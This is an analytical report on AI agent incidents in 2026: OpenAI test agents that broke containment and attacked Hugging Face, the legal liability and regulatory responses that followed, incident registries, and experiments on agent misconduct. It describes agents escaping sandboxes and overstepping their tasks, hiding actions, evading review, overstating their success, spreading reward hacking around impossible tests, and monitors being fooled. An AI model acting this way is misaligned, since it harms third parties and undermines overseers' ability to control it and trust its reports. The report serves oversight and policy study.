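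OpenAI could test the claim properly by rebuilding the July environment on a closed network, including the shared package store and the impossible tasks. It could then run several generations of models there with the same number of copies and the same time limit. If models from 2025 broke out about as often, OpenAI's carelessness would explain nearly everything. If they rarely did, it would explain why the agents could get out in July 2026, but not why the same carelessness would have been mostly harmless a year earlier. OpenAI could also run older models through its existing test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it.

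Whether the incidents were new also depends on what "new" means. Woodward saw no new hacking method, and some of the credentials the agents used were in a public dataset. He did find it striking that the agent combined several vulnerabilities and continued into a live system. The open-door comparison fits Anthropic's cases better, because those models had internet access from the start, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find flaws in Artifactory that neither OpenAI nor the software's developer knew about.

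### What an unexpected action proves

The opposite error is to conclude that because the model did something unexpected, the company could not have prevented it. Nguyen and colleagues worry most about this argument because it would be useful in court. The conclusion follows only if the company had no reason to expect this kind of harm and no available control would have worked without that expectation.

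OpenAI would have difficulty claiming that the harm was unexpected. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone foresaw the exact sequence of events. OpenAI had designed a test of hacking ability, and a system that is good at hacking might obviously hack something. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* magazine that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI might fairly say it was surprised by the agent that attacked Artifactory on May 8, but by July 7, when the tests resumed, it knew that agents had taken over the server.

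The claim about controls is weaker still, because many safeguards work without anyone having to predict the failure. Saxe suggested that OpenAI should have found a way to air gap its test environment, which would have worked whatever the agents were trying to do. Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks it should be standard to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step alone, and he was surprised that OpenAI had added such monitoring only afterwards.

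Surprise would be a real excuse under negligence law if a company had run its agents on an isolated machine, watched them closely, stopped at the first sign of trouble, and still lost control through a route no engineer had considered. If the rising-stakes view is correct, such cases should become more common, which makes it more important to decide in advance who pays for them.

### What the proposed remedies would have changed

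The day after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Klonick, it would apply to companies with $500 million in AI revenue and to models that used at least $100 million of computing in training. Those companies would have to report safety incidents and build the technical means to slow or stop their models. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day.

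A kill switch would have done little for Hugging Face in July. OpenAI could already have stopped the run on June 27, when the staff on call advised against it, but the company had no rule for deciding when to stop a run. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13. A tested switch might have helped after July 20, when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, because the company then took nine days to find and stop the last copy. In the future that Cotra fears, a switch would matter more but be harder to use, because a company cannot shut down a hidden operation until it finds it.

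Klonick objects that a kill switch addresses the problem as OpenAI framed it. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to third parties. She warns that the choice is hard to reverse, citing website cookie notices, which persist although people know they achieve little. The bill also requires incident reports, so it overlaps with her proposals more than her criticism suggests.

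Incident reporting would address the secrecy that made outsiders misjudge the breach. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy noted in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that companies had no federal duty to report on internal models or incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and started a new internal process for reporting safety issues. That disclosure was voluntary, but in October the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force created by President Trump, announced an industry-wide mandate to report and remedy incidents immediately, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. A task force's announcement is easier to reverse than a statute. A reporting rule also prevents harm only if it covers near misses. If OpenAI had been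 required to report the takeover of Artifactory on July 5, someone outside the company could have questioned the restart two days later.

Audits would check containment before anything goes wrong. The METR study was a limited substitute, since it began after the attack and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards. Senator Blumenthal calls for mandatory independent auditing like that in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2025. According to his office, the act would require developers of advanced AI to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying it. If "deploying" means releasing a product, the rule would not have covered the prototype behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Klonick notes that most existing and proposed AI rules leave out models that companies use only internally.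 Alan Chan, who led the 2023 paper on increasingly agentic systems, and Sam Manning told Fortune that companies have often not deployed safeguards internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). An audit law therefore has to cover testing and training as well as products.

Someone can be held liable for a harm even if no rule anticipated it. Hawley asked OpenAI, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" The question is difficult in a case like PocketOS, where the customer, the maker of the agent, the maker of the model and the cloud provider all contributed to the loss. In OpenAI's case, the same company trained the main model, built the test, ran the agents and received the warnings. The maker of Artifactory might share some blame for the flaws in its software, but no customer or outside user chose to run the agents.

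How much a company must pay depends on the legal standard. For negligence, which turns on reasonable care, a rule of thumb that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 treats the omission of a precaution as negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that isolating a test costs $1 million and a break-in would cost outsiders $50 million. If the chance of a break-in is 1%, the expected loss is $500,000, and skipping the precaution is not negligent. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $5 million, and it is. The figures are invented, but they show why the dates of OpenAI's warnings matter so much. Each warning gave the company reason to think that *P* was higher than it had assumed.

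Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. Courts already apply this standard to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that advanced AI should be treated the same way, because guardrails will be imperfect and some risk to digital infrastructure will always remain. In the example with a 1% chance, outsiders would bear the expected loss of $500,000 under negligence, but the company would bear it under strict liability. The company would then have a reason to ask whether the test was worth running, and it would gain nothing by proving that nobody had expected the agents' behavior.

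The choice between negligence and strict liability depends on whether agent failures are ordinary software defects or a growing risk from autonomy. If known controls can reduce the danger to an ordinary level, negligence law is probably enough. If a serious risk remains despite reasonable care, strict liability is easier to justify. Liability also depends partly on incident reporting, because neither standard helps a victim who doesn't know who caused the damage. For days after it announced the intrusion, Hugging Face did not know who had caused it.

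Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, thinks models will pursue a goal by any available means unless developers train them otherwise. He also thinks competition gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls unilaterally, which is a reason not to leave safety to them. If he is right, a law that addresses only how models behave or only companies' incentives would miss part of the problem.

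### Where the official inquiries stand

On August 3, Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had "unleashed" an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight". Nguyen and colleagues list individual inquiries by the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida, and one by a coalition of states. On October 14, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot, but that case concerns consumer protection, not the attack on Hugging Face.

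In September, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI as chair of the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management. He said it was reckless of OpenAI to continue testing after it detected the behaviour, and gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He also accused OpenAI of giving the outside investigators too little access (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The subcommittee does not appear to have held a public hearing or published findings.

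Blumenthal separately asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. In the House, Representative Greg Casar had asked for the logs of the July incidents. He called OpenAI's August 31 reply insufficient because the company did not release them, but said it still revealed improper sandboxing. Without the logs, outsiders cannot check much of what OpenAI has said about its own conduct.

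The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began its investigation in the summer. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported in September that the investigation also covered METR, the evaluator that had studied the attack. On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, which a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas demand documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Curi reports that the agency plans to make executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later.

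Subpoenas gather evidence and are not a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC can act against practices unfair or deceptive to consumers. In a deception case, investigators would compare what a company told its customers about safety with what it did, so they could largely avoid the argument over whether the agents were rogue. This focus on customers may limit what the FTC can do for a business such as Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered without any sale or promise having been made to it.

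The European Commission has the most specific powers. Since August 2, its AI Office has enforced the parts of the EU's AI Act that require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic first provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. In October it sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

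Some lawyers argue that the law does not apply to the July attack because it exempts research, and the agents were part of a test, not a product. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December 6 that the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies and had not opened formal proceedings. It could open them in December, or the decision could come in January.

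## What incident counts and behaviour tests show

The official inquiries cover a handful of companies and mostly a few months of 2026. To learn whether agents in general are becoming more dangerous, some researchers have collected hundreds of incidents from public sources. Others have run experiments in which they control what an agent can access and count how often it misbehaves.

### How many recorded cases involve real harm

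In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 events that became public between 2022 and September 5, 2026. They gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, such as security advisories, court records and the press, and merged the duplicates. Each case needed a retrievable source and a quotation showing what happened. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support.

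Of the 487 cases, 184 (38%) involved realised harm, where a real person or organisation suffered a consequence, as opposed to demonstrated capability, where someone only showed that harm was possible. That percentage is a poor measure of the danger of using an agent. In 285 of the cases, researchers had reported a weakness to a vendor or demonstrated an attack, and only five of those cases harmed anyone. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the percentage would fall even if agents were no safer.

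Many of the cases also fall outside the dispute about autonomy. In some, an attacker tricked the agent. In others, a person acted on a chatbot's bad advice, and 44 involved physical machines that do not use generative AI. In 34 cases, or 7% of the registry, a generative AI agent acted, no attacker was involved and someone suffered harm. These cases confirm that agents do damage without an attacker, but they are too few to establish a trend. A company that relied on InjecAgent, the benchmark that hides hostile instructions in an agent's data, would not be testing for such accidents, because all 1,054 of the benchmark's cases involve an attacker.

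In the registry, most of the difference in realised harm between assistants and fully autonomous systems comes from how the cases became public, so it is weaker support for the rising-stakes view than it looks. Among generative agents that acted, harm occurred in 8% of cases involving assistants, which do little without a person, and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 assistant cases are vulnerability reports or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. Among the remaining cases, which are accidents and real attacks, harm occurred in six of seven for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the overall difference as an effect of autonomy.

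### Access or the model's own conduct

None of the main incident collections reliably shows how many failures came from excessive access or poor configuration and how many from the model's choices. Those counts would help decide between the two views.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, come closest to the quality-control view. They sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of breakdown between agents and people. In the most common kind, with 261 cases, an agent went beyond what its user had delegated. They rated autonomy as low in the 453 incidents where a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high in the other 242. All 12 kinds occurred at both levels, but in different forms. Of the 60 cases in which people saw a problem too late to stop it, 54 involved high autonomy.

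Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of a failure depended less on the model's competence than on how people had configured it, such as how much it did between human checks and whether anyone could undo the result. This is plausible, but their data cannot establish it, because the databases do not record whether an agent had a checkpoint. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly more recent, so the comparison is partly between old and new systems. A proper test would vary the configuration while keeping the model and task the same, which they recommend but did not do. They also count chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot as agents, so their total is not a count of the agents discussed here.

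METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and it had 44 of them by June 2026. METR assembled them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It took 18 from its own tests of what models can do, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published safety reports, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that asked not to be named. METR left out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as Anthropic's simulations in which agents covertly changed code or helped a user commit fraud.

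In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and tried to conceal something. In five, it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This favours the quality-control view, at least for early 2026. How well monitoring works depends on what the monitors cover. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a researcher acting in place of a model inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have raised the alarm almost immediately.

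The largest count comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for behaviour that resembles it or might lead to it. They collected 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI and a problem and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model filtered these down to 183,420 posts, which Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence. After removing duplicates, they counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that scored 5 or more.

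Most of these are weak cases. Three quarters scored exactly 5, which means misconduct looked more likely than an ordinary mistake, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the post was not fully credible. None scored 9, and the only 8 went to the agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer, which may not have acted on its own. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also acknowledge that limited ability, such as misunderstanding an instruction, may explain the most harmful incidents better than scheming.

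A fifth count needs more caution. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, report 188 cases in which AI systems harmed organisations without an attacker. They published it for Cyera, a data security company that sells a product for controlling agents and so benefits if customers fear such damage. Their numbers don't add up, either. The three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, which matches neither the 188 cases nor the 344 they say they verified. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, a month after Railway had recovered it. (Kumar and colleagues' employer sells agent security too, but they disclose the conflict and publish their coding rules.)

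| Collection | Cases | Put down to access or configuration | Put down to the model's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | No figure. The agent's access to tools is unknown in every case | No figure. An agent acted in 380 cases, but was not necessarily at fault |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 | No figure, though they give configuration more weight than the model's competence | No figure |
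| METR | 44 | No figure | All, because the rule for inclusion requires it |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 | No figure | Nearly all, by the scoring rule, though some may be ordinary errors |
| Halamish and Tokarev | 188 | 59, in a category that mixes missing restrictions with agents that got around them | No figure |

The only number in the access column, from Halamish and Tokarev, combines cases where an agent had no restrictions with cases where an agent defeated its restrictions. These need to be separated because they are evidence for opposite sides of the dispute.

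### Why a rising count does not show a rising rate

Suppose people run agents a million times in one year and report 10 incidents. The next year they run agents 20 million times and report 40. The number of incidents has quadrupled, but the rate has fallen from 10 per million runs to 2.

The number of agent runs is unknown for all five collections. This matters most for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's main finding, that monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 in five months, a factor of 4.9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether people were just talking about the subject more. Posts that passed the first screening rose only by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI by 1.3, so growing attention is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But OpenClaw and several new models for agents came out during those months. If people were running five times as many agents by March, the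 rate of incidents per agent did not rise. The finding supports the claim that the total number of failures is growing, which is part of the rising-stakes view, but it cannot show that each agent is becoming more dangerous.

Reporting adds a second unknown, because a collection contains only the incidents that somebody made public:

recorded incidents = runs × failure rate × share reported.

In the example, the counts of 10 and 40 could fit either a fall or a rise in the incident rate, depending on the share of incidents people reported. If they reported one in ten in the first year and four in ten in the second, the true number was 100 in both years and the rate fell by 95%. If they reported four in ten in the first year and only one in 100 in the second, because companies had learned to keep quiet, the true number rose from 25 to 4,000 and the rate rose eightfold.

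Reporting is very uneven. Developers post about a deleted database, while a bank may say nothing, and Google did not disclose three break-ins by its models until a newspaper asked. Successful controls are reported even less often, since hardly anyone writes about a deletion that a permission blocked. Researchers also miss published cases. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of the database entries that their search had not selected and found that 8.2% belonged in the collection, which suggests that they missed roughly 230 entries.

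The unit of counting varies too. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), a single entry in the organisation's incident monitor, covers the entire study of 698 incidents. The collections also share cases, such as the matplotlib attack and the deletion at PocketOS, so adding their totals would count some events several times.

Finally, whoever codes an incident has to judge its cause, often from one person's post, and some incidents have two causes. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents contacted real people with malicious files. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and some of its prompts were misconfigured. But some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could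 have completed the task as intended. Recording the cause as only "configuration" or only "model conduct" would leave out part of the explanation.

A better way to find the cause is to rerun the model under changed conditions, as an engineer could have done after the PocketOS deletion. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents, recreate similar situations and examine the training data.

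### Rates from real coding sessions

Two sources do provide a denominator. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used language models to examine about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It looked for agents that weakened a review or monitoring process without permission, or that made their work look more complete or better tested than it was. It counted a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

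In a public collection, 1.9% of agent sessions contained a severe case of evading review and 1.8% a severe case of overstating success. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. The size of the gap suggests that how people use agents strongly affects how often these failures occur, which favours the quality-control view. But the comparison was not controlled. The two groups may have used different models and set different tasks, and Transluce's staff study this kind of misbehaviour professionally.

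Developers publish lower figures. Anthropic reported that one group of unwanted actions by Claude Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long session can contain hundreds. If one completion in 10,000 goes wrong, a session of 200 completions has about a 2% chance of including at least one failure:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02.

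Anthropic and Transluce studied different models and behaviours, so the match with Transluce's 2% is a coincidence. But the comparison shows that a rate can sound negligible or worrying depending on whether the publisher counts responses or jobs.

### Three Claude models in a weakened sandbox

Experimenters know how many times they ran each model and what it could access. Anthropic tested several Claude models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

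The sandbox was weak for all three models, so the difference between 39% and 3% in how often they took advantage of it must come mainly from the models themselves. An investigator who blamed every such case on poor access control would miss that difference. This counts against the simplest version of the quality-control view, in which only the restrictions around the model matter.

It counts at least as much against the idea that more capable models are necessarily more dangerous. Mythos 5.2 is newer than Mythos 5 and better at finding bugs, but it left the sandbox far less often. If the same rates held in ordinary use, Mythos 5.2 would need more than twelve times as many such opportunities to misuse as many as Mythos 5. However, Anthropic also reported that an outside partner saw the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. The company rated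 the incident as low severity.

The 3.1% is open to serious doubt because the model may have recognised the test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and said this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a separate test in which an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

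Suppose, as an extreme case, that Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of the scenarios in Anthropic's sandbox, and took outside files only in the other 4%. Its overall rate of 3.1% would then mean that it took files in about 78% of the scenarios where it did not suspect a test. Nobody has evidence that this happened, and a model can mention a test without changing what it does. But the published figures do not rule it out, so the drop from 39% is good evidence that behaviour improved in tests, but weaker evidence that it improved in real use.

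### Cheating that spreads among agents

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had read one another's messages. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether misconduct spreads this way. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that would fail or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the test, which its instructions forbade.

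When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could see their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but seeing accepted cheats also increased cheating in the other OpenAI models and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

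Several results suggest that developers can control some of the causes of cheating. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though they had no teammates' work to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who were not given it. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied a single cheater, but only 12 did after one warning and two after a second.

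Rejecting the cheats was much less effective. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated, even though nearly every cheat was labelled as rejected. The next agent could still learn how to cheat from the record. Hiding rejected work from other agents would be an ordinary design change, but a developer would have to discover the problem first.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Nothing was labelled. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

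In these experiments, an agent's failure rate depended on what other agents were doing. This supports the rising-stakes view in a way that incident counts cannot, because wider use is usually thought to increase the number of actions but not the failure rate. A company that tested its agents one by one would have badly underestimated that rate. Large teams alone did not lead to much cheating, since only two of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 when they had no record to read. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and gave every agent an impossible test, so the percentages don't predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

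### Teams and the missing safety lead

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which no agent cheats but none takes responsibility for the overall result. In the main example, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500.

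The goals were incompatible. The test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and savings. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent's choice with that of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They ran each arrangement about 30 times.

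| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 percentage points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about −59 |

For Mythos Preview, that means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients, on average. Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear trend with capability across their tests. In this table, teams seem to become less safe as models become more capable, but on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model.

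The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each assume that someone else will help. The manager divided the program into eight parts. Agents often tested only their own part, so they were less likely to discover that the finished program missed sick patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore the problem or treat it as another agent's job. People usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, but here that left nobody in charge of the result.

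Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and made one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Teams that took both steps performed about as safely as a single agent, even in their worst runs.

Of these tests, this one gives the strongest experimental support for the quality-control view, because the model stayed the same and a familiar management practice closed the gap. But the patients were synthetic and all the models came from Anthropic. The agents were also cooperative, so Srinivasan and colleagues did not test whether the safety lead could restrain agents that were trying to get around it. A safety lead that runs on the same model as its teammates may also share their blind spots.
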